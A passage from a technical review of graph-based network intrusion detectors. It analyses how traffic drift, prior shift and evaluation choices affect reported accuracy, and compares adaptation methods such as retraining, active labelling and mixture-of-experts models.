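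Recent work on a related problem, detecting intrusions from the activity logs of individual computers, supports the same conclusion. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) criticises random splits for mixing future behaviour into the training data, and sets its thresholds without using data from the test period.

Tests of supervised flow classifiers such as E-GraphSAGE have lagged in splitting training and test data by date, partly because such a split is harder for them. Many lateral-movement detectors learn what normal traffic looks like, so they can train on the quiet period before an attack. A supervised classifier needs examples of the attacks, and testers often record each type in a single block. In Roy and Minu's dataset, denial of service came first and DNS beaconing last, so a single cut-off date would leave some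 attacks with no training examples. Venturi and colleagues avoided this by splitting each attack separately. For ransomware, injection and XSS, the split falls within a single day of the same attack, so flows from one episode can still end up in both the training and test sets.

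## Drift in traffic and the accuracy it costs

Venturi and colleagues found that most detectors trained on one day of an attack could still recognise it on another. A network changes far more over months, as staff adopt new software, a company moves its servers to a cloud provider, and attackers pick up new tools. How much accuracy a detector loses depends on what has changed, and several experiments described as drift tests measure something else.

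### What can change

A supervised detector learns from pairs of inputs $X$ (the features of a flow and, in a graph model, those of its neighbours) and labels $Y$ (benign or malicious). Traffic has drifted if these pairs follow a different distribution in use than they did in training. The change can be in:

- The inputs, $P(X)$. If staff start holding video meetings, the network carries more long flows with many bytes, but the same things still count as attacks.
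- The class frequencies, $P(Y)$. A botnet infection might raise the malicious share of traffic from 0.1% to 5% for a week, while the flows of each class look the same as before. This is known as prior shift.
- The relation between input and label, $P(Y \mid X)$. A connection from a home address to a company's remote-desktop port may once have meant a break-in. After staff begin working from home, identical flows are mostly harmless.

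Papers use different names for these changes. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses "data drift" for changes in how often familiar behaviours occur and "concept drift" for changes in the behaviours themselves. Jiang and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change over time in a graph's statistical properties, including changes in who connects to whom. A paper about concept drift might therefore be about a busier network or a new kind of attack.

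Drift is hardest to notice when the relation between input and label changes. Michel and colleagues point out that the features can keep the same distribution while the correct decision boundary moves. An operator who monitors only feature averages would miss this change and would need newly labeled flows to detect it.

Prior shift is easier to calculate. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flow with features $x$ is malicious:

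$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid x)}{P(\text{benign} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{malicious})}{P(x \mid \text{benign})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{benign})}$$

Suppose 10% of the training flows were malicious, and a well-calibrated detector gives some flow a 50% chance of being an attack. The odds of an attack in the training data were 1 to 9, so the flow's features must be nine times as common among attacks as among benign flows. If only 1% of traffic is now malicious, the odds for the same flow are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%, but the detector still outputs 50%. Its recall and false-positive rate stay the same, so its precision falls, as in the earlier base-rate table.

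### What a graph adds

A GNN uses the surrounding flows as well as the flow it is classifying, so an identical attack can get a different embedding when other users' traffic changes. A classifier that examines each flow separately would receive the same input each time the attack was repeated exactly.

Traffic can drift in several ways. A server may become more popular, which raises its degree (the number of flows at its node). A time window may cover a busier hour, which makes the whole graph larger. On a backbone network, *MalMoE* found that the number of flows and the bytes per packet varied over a week. Flows can also get new neighbours. If an office puts 50 laptops behind one shared internet address, a graph of IP addresses merges 50 nodes into one, and the average at that node covers 50 people's browsing.

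The effect of growth depends on how the model combines neighbouring flows. Take a server that receives 90 benign flows and 10 malicious probes, and a single feature, bytes, scaled so that each benign flow has the value 0.40 and each probe 0.04:

| Traffic at the server | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90 benign, no attack | 36.0 | 0.400 |
| 90 benign, 10 malicious | 36.4 | 0.364 |
| All traffic doubles: 180 benign, 20 malicious | 72.8 | 0.364 |
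| Only benign traffic doubles: 180 benign, 10 malicious | 72.4 | 0.381 |

If all traffic doubles, a model that adds up its neighbours gets an input twice as large, while a model that averages them gets the same input as before. If only benign traffic doubles, the average moves almost halfway back to its attack-free value. With $b$ benign and $m$ malicious flows, whose average feature values are $\mu_b$ and $\mu_m$, the attack moves the mean by

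$$\frac{m}{b+m}\,(\mu_b - \mu_m)$$

so the signal shrinks as $b$ grows. E-GraphSAGE averages, which protects it from uniform growth but not from this dilution. In a summing model, the ten probes always add 0.4, but the ordinary difference between a quiet hour and a busy one is many times larger.

### Four situations that papers call drift

Researchers use the word "drift" for at least four different situations:

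- One network over time. Most of the machines stay, and the traffic changes gradually or in jumps. A test trains on earlier weeks and classifies later ones.
- A move to another network. The hosts, services, traffic volume and malicious share may all differ at once. A test trains on one dataset and classifies another that has the same features.
- A change in the feature extractor. The traffic stays the same, but a different program, or a new version of the old one, turns it into flows. The corrected version of CICFlowMeter, for example, turns the same packets into fewer flows.
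- New attack types. Benign traffic may be unchanged, but the malicious flows include something that the training data lacked. A supervised classifier may well miss it, while an anomaly detector has a chance if the attack looks unusual.

Changing the preprocessing can also change a detector's measured performance, even when the traffic stays the same. When Zhao and Hassan switched Euler to their common preprocessing, its average precision rose from 0.035 to 0.423 on LANL and fell from 0.348 to 0.133 on OpTC.

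Training on one public dataset and testing on another often changes the monitored network, the feature extractor and the attacks all at once. The NetFlow v2 datasets at least share a feature set, but a drop in accuracy between two of them could still come from new machines, new attacks or a different proportion of malicious traffic.

### REAL-IoT's merged dataset

Zhan and colleagues set out to measure drift for Anomal-E, E-GraphSAGE and CAGN-GAT Fusion. They mapped NetFlow versions of BoT-IoT, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and UNSW-NB15 to a common format. The format's twelve flow fields are the two addresses, the two ports, the protocol, the application protocol, the bytes and packets in each direction, the TCP flags and the duration.

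Where a dataset was too large, they sampled it by class, keeping a larger share of rare attacks than of common ones. They computed the feature scaling from training data only and built graphs whose nodes are IP addresses. Finally, they merged the three sources into one dataset. The scores, with accuracy first and F1 second, were:

| Test data | Anomal-E | E-GraphSAGE | CAGN-GAT Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
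| NF-BoT-IoT-v2 | 0.488 / 0.641 | 0.983 / 0.984 | 0.940 / 0.969 |
| NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2 | 0.945 / 0.977 | 0.640 / 0.736 | 0.929 / 0.908 |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 0.974 / 0.973 | 0.974 / 0.980 | 0.696 / 0.182 |
| Merged | 0.945 / 0.977 | 0.675 / 0.884 | 0.851 / 0.823 |

Each detector does badly on a different dataset. Zhan and colleagues suggest that Anomal-E's unsupervised embeddings miss patterns specific to IoT devices, that E-GraphSAGE's averaging is sensitive to differences in features and graph structure, and that the common format removed context that CAGN-GAT Fusion needs. They take Anomal-E's score of 0.977 on the merged data as a sign that it generalises well.

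These scores probably do not measure drift. The protocol describes a drift test that trains a model on flows from some sources and tests it on flows from others, but the set-up specifies a 70/30 split for each individual dataset and for the merged one. The results table also lists a test dataset but no separate training source. The scores therefore probably come from the 70/30 splits, in which the training and test flows have the same origin. In the merged dataset, all three networks appear on both sides of the split, so a high score shows that a model can learn three networks at once, but not how well it would perform on a fourth.

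The only remaining evidence of drift is the gap between these scores and those in the detectors' original papers. Those differ in other ways too:

- E-GraphSAGE's original scores come from NF-BoT-IoT and NF-ToN-IoT, earlier editions with fewer features.
- CAGN-GAT Fusion's come from KDD Cup 1999 and three other datasets that are not in NetFlow format, and from a graph that links similar records.
- Anomal-E's come from two of the same v2 datasets, but Caville and colleagues gave each class equal weight in F1. On NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2, its F1 appears to rise from 0.881 to 0.977 while its accuracy falls from 0.975 to 0.945.

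The low scores also have explanations that don't involve drift. CAGN-GAT Fusion's F1 of 0.182 and precision of 0.102 on UNSW-NB15 imply a recall of about 0.84, so the detector caught most of the attacks, but about 90% of its alerts were false. Combined with the accuracy, these scores also imply that it flagged about 31% of benign flows and that about 4% of the test flows were malicious. That 4% matches the dataset, which suggests that 0.182 is the F1 for attacks alone, although the table labels it a weighted average. A weighted F1 for the same predictions would be about 0.79.

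Anomal-E probably struggles with BoT-IoT because its final stage looks for unusual flows, and nearly all flows in this dataset are attacks, so the benign ones are unusual. *Are We There Yet?* excluded BoT-IoT and similar datasets from its tests because of problems like this. Some consist of more than 90% attacks, which makes them unsuitable for training detectors that need to learn normal traffic.

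The choice of graph may have hurt E-GraphSAGE on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The original design uses address-port pairs as nodes, but this graph used IP addresses, so the model can't separate an attacker's malicious flows to a server from the same attacker's harmless ones. Nobody has tested whether this explains the accuracy of 0.640.

Anomal-E's F1 of 0.977 on the merged data can't be right. A weighted F1 is never higher than the average of weighted precision and accuracy, because a harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same numbers. Here that average is 0.961. The 0.977 can't be the F1 for one class either, because that would require an accuracy of at least 0.955, which is higher than the reported accuracy. E-GraphSAGE's F1 of 0.884 on the merged data is also too high, since its limit is 0.810.

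Zhan and colleagues also report scores on unaltered traffic for models trained on the merged data, as a baseline for their attack experiments. Anomal-E has an accuracy of 0.81, a recall of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.17, so it misses nine out of ten attacks. E-GraphSAGE has an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.675 in their other results for the merged data. Only CAGN-GAT Fusion scores about the same in both sets of results. Until someone resolves this contradiction, we can't tell from the merged results which detector generalises best.

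### The Raspberry Pi testbed

Zhan and colleagues also did a small test of whether two of the detectors transfer to a new network. They built a small physical network and ran the detectors on it without training them on its traffic.

The network had five Raspberry Pi computers. Four imitated smart-home devices, using message patterns copied from an Amazon Echo Dot. The fifth launched a port scan and several kinds of denial-of-service attack, some with forged source addresses. A laptop acted as the wireless access point and recorded the packets, and CICFlowMeter turned them into 4,161 flows.

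| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-GraphSAGE | 0.869 | 0.963 | 0.914 |
| CAGN-GAT Fusion | 0.761 | 0.964 | 0.850 |

Both detectors caught about 96% of the malicious flows. Zhan and colleagues see this as good generalisation with a moderate loss from drift. The attacks were familiar, however, since floods and scans make up much of the public datasets. Estimating how much the move to a new network reduced detection would also require the score of a detector trained on the testbed itself. Comparison with a flow-by-flow classifier would show whether the graph helped.

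False alarms are a bigger concern than the F1 scores suggest. Judging by the scores, about 35% of the flows were malicious, and E-GraphSAGE flagged about 8% of the benign flows and CAGN-GAT Fusion about 16%. With 100 benign flows for every malicious one, the same error rates would reduce precision to about 0.11 and 0.06, respectively. The benign traffic came from four devices running similar scripts for about an hour, so a home with many real devices could well produce more false alarms.

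The testbed also used a different feature extractor, CICFlowMeter, which doesn't report the application protocol, so Zhan and colleagues inferred it from port numbers. They left out Anomal-E because it needs 40 features, some of which they couldn't reproduce. But the common format has only twelve flow fields, so Anomal-E may not have used the same inputs as the other two detectors in the earlier tests.

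### New networks and later traffic

*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes a small but growing number of cross-dataset tests for detectors that don't use graphs. In one of them, unsupervised models lost, on average, a substantial part of their detection performance when tested on a different dataset. Similar tests that compare trained graph detectors with a flow-by-flow model seem to be missing. The closest evidence comes from graph detectors that researchers retrained on a new network and from tests on later traffic.

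*Are We There Yet?* took the retraining approach. The researchers sampled one day of traffic from a large enterprise and added simulated attacks modelled on those of three hacking groups (OilRig, Sandworm and Wizard Spider). They trained five graph detectors on the hours before each attack and tested them on the rest of the day. They tuned the settings on the test data, which should have inflated the scores.

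Recall was at least 0.849 in 17 of the 18 tests, which included two versions of Argus. Precision was at most 0.051 in all but two. In the Sandworm test, Argus without flow features caught 528 attack events and flagged 1,529,202 benign ones, or about 2,900 false alarms per attack event caught. Fresh training on the new network was not enough to keep false alarms manageable, at least when attacks were this rare. Because the researchers retrained every detector, the tests don't measure how a trained model transfers.

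Zhao and Hassan used the same enterprise trace, which they call Campus, as one of their four datasets. They trained on earlier events, chose a threshold on the next part and tested on the last. Their control, GIDS-Lite, uses graph information such as node degrees and how often two machines have communicated before, but it has no graph encoder. It compresses these features with principal component analysis and raises an alarm if it can't reconstruct an event well from the compressed version.

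The malicious share often changed between the period for choosing the threshold and the test period:

| Dataset | Malicious share, threshold period | Malicious share, test period | GIDS-Lite average precision | Best graph detector's average precision | GIDS-Lite precision | GIDS-Lite false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.322 | 0.915 (Pikachu) | 0.178 | 5.6% |
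| LANL | 12.5% | 0.6% | 0.510 | 0.620 (VGRNN) | 0.245 | 1.3% |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 29% | 30% | 0.980 | 0.808 (Pikachu) | 0.976 | 0.9% |
| OpTC | 22% | 98% | 0.993 | 0.987 (Pikachu) | 0.986 | 58.7% |

On CIC-IDS2017, the malicious share hardly changed and the threshold kept working. On LANL, attacks became about twenty times rarer. GIDS-Lite's figures on LANL imply a recall of about 0.71. At that recall and the same false-positive rate, a malicious share of 12.5% would have given a precision of about 0.89 instead of 0.245. Prior shift alone could therefore explain most of the difference.

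It can't explain the 58.7% false-positive rate on OpTC, which depends only on benign events. Either the benign events looked different in the test period or the threshold was poor from the start. However, the rate is estimated from only 230 benign events.

The graph detectors had threshold problems too. VGRNN had an average precision of 0.445 on Campus, so it ranked many malicious events above benign ones, but at its fixed threshold it detected no attack campaigns. Euler flagged every benign event in the same data.

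To find out whether the graph encoder helps, Zhao and Hassan also tried 240 combinations of components on each dataset. On average, configurations without a graph encoder did best on LANL and were within 0.005 of the best on OpTC, while message passing did best on Campus and CIC-IDS2017. These tests preserve time order, but they don't track a detector from one month to the next, so they don't measure how quickly accuracy declines.

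Michel and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers, not a GNN, over successive periods of UGR16, a dataset of flows from an internet access network. The classifiers used hand-designed graph features. Some of these describe communities, meaning groups of machines that communicate mostly with each other, and others summarise the whole graph using the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix built from its connections. The reasoning is that a scan has to create connections that wouldn't otherwise exist, whatever its packets look like.

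They compared feature sets on "retained expectancy", their own measure of how well detection holds up over time. In the last test period of one training scenario, plain NetFlow features scored 0.383, community features scored 0.523, and a set of features chosen because they drift little scored 0.603.

This suggests that the shape of a traffic graph can stay informative for longer than the sizes and durations of flows. The result may not hold for E-GraphSAGE, because it builds its embeddings from averages of flow features, and those averages drift when byte counts and durations do.

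### When edges make drift worse

Bitcoin fraud research offers a comparison, with transactions in place of flows. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) re-tested GNNs on the Elliptic dataset, 46,564 labeled transactions in 49 time steps. The models trained on the first 34 steps and classified the last 15, during which the share of fraud fell from 11.6% to 0.3%.

A random forest that classified each transaction separately had an F1 of 0.821, against 0.689 for GraphSAGE, the best of the GNNs. The random forest had some graph information, because the dataset's features include summaries of neighbouring transactions. Learned message passing therefore did worse than a simpler use of similar information, but the graph itself may still be useful.

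Maganti then tested GraphSAGE with different edges. Its F1 was 0.290 with the real edges, 0.316 with none and 0.380 with randomly shuffled ones. The proposed explanation is that fraudulent transactions mostly have legitimate neighbours, so message passing makes them look legitimate. The same could happen with malicious flows to a busy server.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The score of 0.290 with real edges is far below GraphSAGE's 0.689 in the main comparison, so the edge experiment seems to have used a much weaker version of the model. GraphSAGE also did better there than a neural network that used no edges and had an F1 of 0.549.

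Maganti attributes the late drop in accuracy to prior shift because the overall distribution of features hardly changed. But prior shift lowers precision without affecting recall, and Maganti describes a drop in recall. The fraudulent transactions themselves may have changed, which would barely affect a comparison of all transactions because only 0.3% are fraudulent. The graph could also have contributed. As fraud gets rarer, each remaining fraudulent transaction is likely to have fewer fraudulent neighbours, so a GNN's input for it changes even if its own features stay the same.

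## Keeping a detector accurate as traffic changes

Network traffic changes a lot even within a day. *MalMoE* analyzes 30-second measurements from a backbone network, which carries traffic between other networks, taken from 23 to 30 April 2025. The number of flows was lowest at about 5 a.m. and peaked at about 3 p.m. with up to four times as many. Bytes per packet followed the same daily cycle and varied by a factor of up to three.

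An operator can update the detector as traffic changes, or try to build one that copes without updates. The main approaches need different amounts of labeling and computation:

| Approach | Labels needed after deployment | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | A new set for every update | Full training each time |
| Detecting drift before retraining | A new set after each drift alarm, and a steady supply if the alarm depends on errors | Constant monitoring, less frequent training |
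| Labeling selected flows | A small share of new flows, often around 1% | Scoring all new flows, then retraining |
| Training on varied data | None | Longer initial training |
| Switching between specialised models | None | Training and running several models |

### Retraining

The simplest approach is to collect recent traffic, label it and train the detector again every week or month. Labeling takes the most work, because an analyst often can't tell from a flow record alone whether the flow was part of an attack, and may have to examine the machines at both ends. A graph detector also needs the flows around each labeled one, so the operator has to keep whole time windows of traffic.

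A detector trained only on new traffic may stop recognising attacks that haven't occurred recently (catastrophic forgetting). Training on old and new traffic together reduces this risk but takes longer each time. *SPIDER* (Amalapuram, Tamma and Channappayya, 2024) points out that earlier methods for handling rare attacks stored labeled samples from every past period. Storing these samples takes up memory and raises privacy concerns, since flow records contain addresses.

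Retraining also relies on the next few days resembling the last few. Michel and colleagues tested this on UGR16 with XGBoost, a model built from decision trees. They divided five weeks of traffic into half-weeks and tested a model on each one after training it on the half-week before. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. With plain NetFlow features, the MCC fell to 0.046 in the second half of the third week, so a model only days old was practically useless. When they trained and tested within the same half-week, the MCC averaged 0.934. The random split used in that test probably inflated the score, but the gap is still very large.

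A detector can also leave flows unclassified when its confidence is low, which reduces the need for updates. *Toward Feasible Machine Learning Model Updates* reports that a detector with this "reject option" kept its accuracy for long periods without updates while rejecting 8% of events. With periodic updates, it rejected only 2%. Labels could arrive up to three months late, only 2% of new events needed them, and computing time fell to 3.2%. But a person or another system still has to handle the rejected events. On the backbone network, where 30 seconds of traffic contained about 200,000 flows, a 2% rejection rate would leave about 4,000 flows unclassified every 30 seconds.

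### Detecting drift before retraining

An operator can save effort by retraining only when traffic has drifted. *Toward Concept-Drift in Online Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) presents a system that tracks the detector's errors over a short and a long period. If the two trends diverge, the system replaces the classifier with one trained on the changed traffic. However, counting errors requires correct labels, so any delay in labeling also delays drift detection.

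Other methods monitor the traffic itself and need no labels. Michel and colleagues describe one, TEDA-CDD, which compares a reference model of the data with a current one and reports drift when they differ too much. This kind of monitor can raise alarms over harmless changes. On the backbone network, for example, comparing each night's traffic with the previous afternoon's would probably show drift every day. The monitor can also miss a change in the attacks if they are too rare to affect the overall distribution.

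### Labeling selected flows

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which new flows an analyst should label. Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) describe in *INSOMNIA* an intrusion detector that doesn't use a graph and updates its model continuously. It uses active learning to speed up the updates and estimated labels to reduce the analyst's work. They tested it with an extended version of TESSERACT, a framework for evaluating malware detectors in time order, and concluded that accounting for drift is vital.

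Estimated labels take little effort to produce, but training on them can reinforce the model's errors. If the model classifies a new botnet as benign and then trains on that label, it becomes more confident in the mistake. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Evolving Network Environments* (2025) presents NetSight, which uses estimated labels instead of manual ones. To prevent forgetting, NetSight uses knowledge distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce some of the old model's behaviour. On three long-term datasets, its F1 was up to 11.72% higher than that of methods that use manual labels. However, distillation could also preserve the old model's mistakes.

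In *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine manual labels with synthetic attack data. They first measured how much drift reduces the accuracy of a small neural network that doesn't use a graph. On UGR16, the network's F1 was 0.96 when they trained and tested it on July traffic, but 0.69 when they tested the July model on August traffic.

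Their system, NetGuard, fits one statistical model to the labeled training data, $L$, and another to the new unlabeled data, $U$. Both are Gaussian mixtures, which describe data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Each new flow $x$ gets the score

$$I(x) = p(x; U) - p(x; L)$$

so a flow scores high if it is typical of the new traffic but was unusual in the old. An analyst labels the highest-scoring flows. For attack types that make up less than 5% of the enlarged training set, a generative model then creates additional examples. A filter removes those that look benign, and the detector trains on the rest.

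The formula could work badly for rare attacks. Suppose a common new kind of benign flow has a likelihood of 0.30 in the new data and 0.02 in the old, while a rare new attack has likelihoods of 0.01 and 0.0001. Subtracting the old likelihood from the new gives the benign flow a score of 0.28 and the attack about 0.01, so the benign flow gets the label. However, Gupta and colleagues call these quantities log-likelihoods. If they subtracted logarithms, the attack would score higher (4.6 against 2.7).

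They tested NetGuard by training on CIC-IDS2017 and adapting to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and the other way round:

| Method | Share of new data labeled | F1, 2017 to 2018 | F1, 2018 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0% | 0.606 | 0.583 |
| Label the flows the model is least sure about | 1% | 0.742 | 0.844 |
| CLUE, which also seeks variety | 1% | 0.797 | 0.960 |
| NetGuard's selection alone | 1% | 0.818 | 0.962 |
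| NetGuard with synthetic attacks | 1% | 0.860 | 0.980 |
| Train on all the new training data | 100% | 0.932 | 0.990 |

Labeling a few flows recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the choice of flows also mattered. Given about 800 labels, the uncertainty-based method used 578 on a single type of denial-of-service attack and none on bots, while NetGuard's selection covered every class. NetGuard's advantage over CLUE was small, however, and CLUE did slightly better with fewer labels when adapting from 2018 data to 2017 data.

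The test was easier than live use. About three quarters of the flows in the 2018 sample were attacks, so almost any selection would include many of them. On a network where attacks are rare, new kinds of harmless traffic could use up most of the labels. The dataset supplied the labels, so the test also left out analysts' mistakes. NetGuard starts adapting when performance drops, but an operator needs labels beyond the 1% to notice a drop. On a network as large as the backbone network, even 1% would mean 2,000 labels every half-minute.

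The first dataset has 10 victim machines and the second has 420, so this experiment measures adaptation to a different network as much as change over time.

NetGuard's synthetic examples would be harder to use in a GNN. A generated flow can combine an address and a port that never occurred together, and adding it to the graph would create a connection that never existed. The developer would have to decide where to attach each synthetic flow and what traffic to put around it.

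### Graph features that drift less

Michel and colleagues tried to avoid retraining by choosing features that stay stable. Their XGBoost models use graph-derived features but no GNN. They considered E-GraphSAGE but found it unsuited to their large, sparse graphs, so we can't tell from their results whether a GNN would have stayed accurate longer.

The study built two graphs from the UGR16 flows, one with IP addresses as nodes and one with address-port pairs, using windows of 5 and 20 minutes. The Louvain algorithm divided each graph into communities. For each community, the study computed the number of nodes, the average degree, the density, and two measures comparing its internal and external connections.

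They also computed how communities changed from one window to the next. If $V_t$ is the set of nodes in a community at time $t$, its stability is

$$\frac{|V_t \cap V_{t+1}| - |V_t \triangle V_{t+1}|}{|V_t \cup V_{t+1}|}$$

where $\triangle$ means the nodes that belong to only one of the two sets. If a community of ten machines loses two and gains two, eight remain, four have changed and there are twelve in total, which gives (8 − 4) / 12, or 0.33.

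The spectral features, which come from the Laplacian's eigenvalues, are:

- Connectedness depends on the number of separate pieces in the graph.
- Flooding averages the smallest non-zero eigenvalues, which are meant to reflect load around central machines.
- Wiriness averages the largest eigenvalues, which respond to dense or heavy communication.
- Asymmetry counts the distinct gaps between successive eigenvalues.

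Connectedness is $e^{1/Z - 1}$ for a graph with $Z$ separate pieces, which is 1 for a single piece, 0.41 for ten and 0.37 for a thousand. A sparse traffic graph has many pieces, so this feature could be very stable simply because the formula gives nearly the same value for any large $Z$.

Michel and colleagues expect these features to be steadier because an attack's purpose determines which connections it makes. In UGR16, a scan appears as one attacker-victim pair in the address graph, but in the address-port graph it starts as several stars that merge into larger structures. A denial-of-service attack forms a star within a minute. An attacker could still scan slowly enough that only a few connections fall within each window.

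To select features, Michel and colleagues gave each one a "t-robustness" score between 0 and 1. Let $\bar d$ be the average change in its distribution from one period to the next, $\bar s$ the average change in its standard deviation, and $\bar c$ the average distance from its distribution in the first period, all scaled to between 0 and 1. The score is

$$\min\left(1 - \frac{\bar s + \bar d}{2},\; 1 - \bar c\right)$$

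The second term penalises features that drift slowly but steadily. To be kept, a feature had to score above 0.75, contribute enough to an initial XGBoost model and not be too similar to the other kept features.

The ranking only partly supports the idea that graph features are more stable. Type of service, a field that marks a packet's priority, scored 0.9998 and source port scored 0.969, both better than any graph feature. Seven of the ten most stable features survived the selection: these two, flow duration, and four features from the address-port graph.

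In one scenario, they trained on the first two days and never updated the model:

| Features | Average MCC without drift | MCC in the second half of week 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain NetFlow | 0.934 | 0.030 |
| NetFlow and community features | 0.989 | 0.417 |
| Selected stable features | 0.975 | 0.316 |

Community features helped a great deal where plain features failed, but they did not keep the detector usable throughout. In the first half of week 5, the detector's MCC was only 0.068 with the selected features, against 0.027 with plain NetFlow.

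This makes their "retained expectancy" of 0.603 for the selected features less impressive. Their formula divides a running average of MCC by the first score, so good early results keep it high even after detection has failed. They also appear to have measured stability over the whole dataset, including the test weeks, which an operator couldn't do in advance. Training on five days instead of two lowered the average MCC of the community features by 0.22, so the results depend heavily on the choice of training days.

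The spectral features did little better than plain NetFlow. Michel and colleagues used a random sample of 150,000 flows because eigenvalues are slow to compute. Sampling thins the graph, as a random split does, so this was a poor test of features that describe the graph's shape.

### Varied training data and MalMoE's experts

Training on varied data requires no new labels. The developer either combines traffic from several networks or alters the training traffic to imitate future changes. The detector may still fail when traffic changes in a way the developer didn't anticipate. *MalMoE* argues that a single model can't learn to handle every kind of drift, and uses several specialised models instead.

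It focuses on drift in flow statistics, such as bytes and duration, and in graph scale, meaning the number of connections. To find out how each affects detection, its authors built a dataset from the infiltration attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with half of the flows malicious. They imitated drift in flow statistics by shifting feature values and adding noise, and drift in scale by deleting random flows. Each model received the features of a flow along with a description of its two endpoints, either the average features of their flows or their degree. "Varied training" below means that the training graphs had similar changes. The accuracy was:

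| Model | No drift | Flow statistics drift | Graph scale drifts | Both drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average features | 0.970 | 0.588 | 0.866 | 0.619 |
| Degree | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.612 | 0.575 |
| Both in one model | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.752 | 0.732 |
| Average features, varied training | 0.972 | 0.957 | 0.874 | 0.865 |
| Both in one model, varied training | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.891 | 0.915 |
| MalMoE, experts without varied training | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.921 | 0.719 |
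| MalMoE | 0.988 | 0.977 | 0.916 | 0.919 |

Averages failed when flow statistics changed, and degrees failed when the graph shrank. Graph structure is therefore not steadier than flow features in general.

MalMoE combines the two with a mixture of experts, a design in which a "gate" decides which model to use for each input. For a flow from $u$ to $v$ with features $f_{uv}$, each expert receives

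$$\left[h_u \,\Vert\, h_v \,\Vert\, f_{uv}\right]$$

where $h$ is either the average or the degree. The expert is a small ordinary neural network. It uses information about immediate neighbours, as a one-layer GNN would, but without learned message passing. Adding more layers made the expert based on averages less robust to changes in graph scale.

The gate is another small network. Its input includes the average of all the flow embeddings in the graph, because a single flow may not reveal that traffic has drifted. For example, an attacking machine at night may have the same degree as a harmless machine in the afternoon. The whole graph is smaller at night, which indicates that degrees are unreliable, so the gate should choose the expert that uses averages.

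Training has two stages:

1. The experts learn to classify flows, with varied training data.
2. The gate learns to choose whichever expert had the smaller error, using only the flows on which the experts disagree.

In the tests, the gate chose the better expert 84% of the time overall and 78% of the time when both kinds of drift were present. Removing the graph summary lowered final accuracy only slightly, from 0.950 to 0.947.

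The main comparison used four public datasets and the synthetic one, with artificial drift in the test graphs. The overall results were:

| Detector | Accuracy without drift | Accuracy with drift | F1 with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetBeacon (random forest on single flows) | 0.915 | 0.529 | 0.311 |
| HyperVision (graph anomaly detector) | 0.787 | 0.712 | 0.627 |
| E-GraphSAGE | 0.962 | 0.717 | 0.632 |
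| MalMoE | 0.972 | 0.966 | 0.948 |

HyperVision even had its threshold tuned on the test set. But most of MalMoE's lead over E-GraphSAGE may come from varied training. On the synthetic dataset, E-GraphSAGE has the same scores as the average-features model without varied training, with an accuracy of 0.691 averaged over the three drift conditions. Varied training alone raises that model's accuracy to 0.898, a single model with both kinds of node features reaches 0.930, and MalMoE reaches 0.938. Switching between experts therefore added less than one percentage point over a single model with the same information and similar training.

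The artificial drift also resembles the changes in the training data, which favours any model trained on varied data. Deleting flows can only shrink a graph, so it imitates a quiet night well enough but not a company that doubles its number of machines.

A test on real backbone traffic avoids these problems. MalMoE and E-GraphSAGE were trained on six graphs covering about three minutes of one afternoon, then used to classify the next 48 hours of traffic. At three in the morning on the first night, E-GraphSAGE had an F1 of 0.833 and MalMoE 0.888. On the second night, the scores were 0.837 and 0.930. Real daily drift was much less damaging than artificial drift, and MalMoE reduced the loss. Training on a full day of traffic, including the night, might give the same benefit, but the test did not include that baseline. The labels came from IXP Scrubber, another machine learning tool, so the scores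 measure agreement with that tool rather than with confirmed attacks. Two days is also too short to test the effects of new software or new attackers.

MalMoE processed 858,646 flows per second on a single graphics card, including the time to build the graph. An operator could add experts for other kinds of drift, but each would have to rely on a feature that stays stable. When all the experts are wrong, the gate cannot select a correct prediction, as the accuracy of 0.719 without varied training shows.

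### Updating on traffic an attacker can shape

An attacker can poison a detector that learns from live traffic by influencing its training data so that the updated model makes mistakes the attacker can exploit. For example, someone planning to steal data could start with small transfers to an outside server and increase them slowly. If the detector labels each transfer as benign and trains on it, the eventual theft may look normal.

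Manual labels make this harder, but the attacker can still influence which flows the analyst sees. A burst of strange but harmless connections could use up the labeling budget while the real attack goes unlabeled. In a graph detector, the attacker could also add harmless flows around a server to change the averages that the model learns to associate with benign traffic. *ENIDrift* (2022), which presents an ensemble detector that doesn't use a GNN, treats crafted attacks on the model as part of real-world drift.

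None of the adaptation experiments above tested poisoning on a detector that classifies flows in a graph, so they don't show how well such an attack would work. The closest evidence comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. *Adaptive graph attention-based federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* describes an earlier system, FedKD-IDS, that had an accuracy of 79% when half of the participants deliberately reversed their labels, while a comparison method fell to about 20%. The system proposed in the article does use a graph, but its nodes are the participating devices, and it helps the server decide whose updates to trust.

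A participant in federated learning can submit false labels or alter the model update directly. An outsider who can only send traffic has much less control, so an ordinary detector is probably in less danger than the drop to 20% suggests. The risk is likely to be greatest for systems such as NetSight that replace the analyst's labels with their own estimates. MalMoE avoids this risk after deployment because it stops learning, but this means it can't learn to recognise new attacks.

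## What an attacker can know and change

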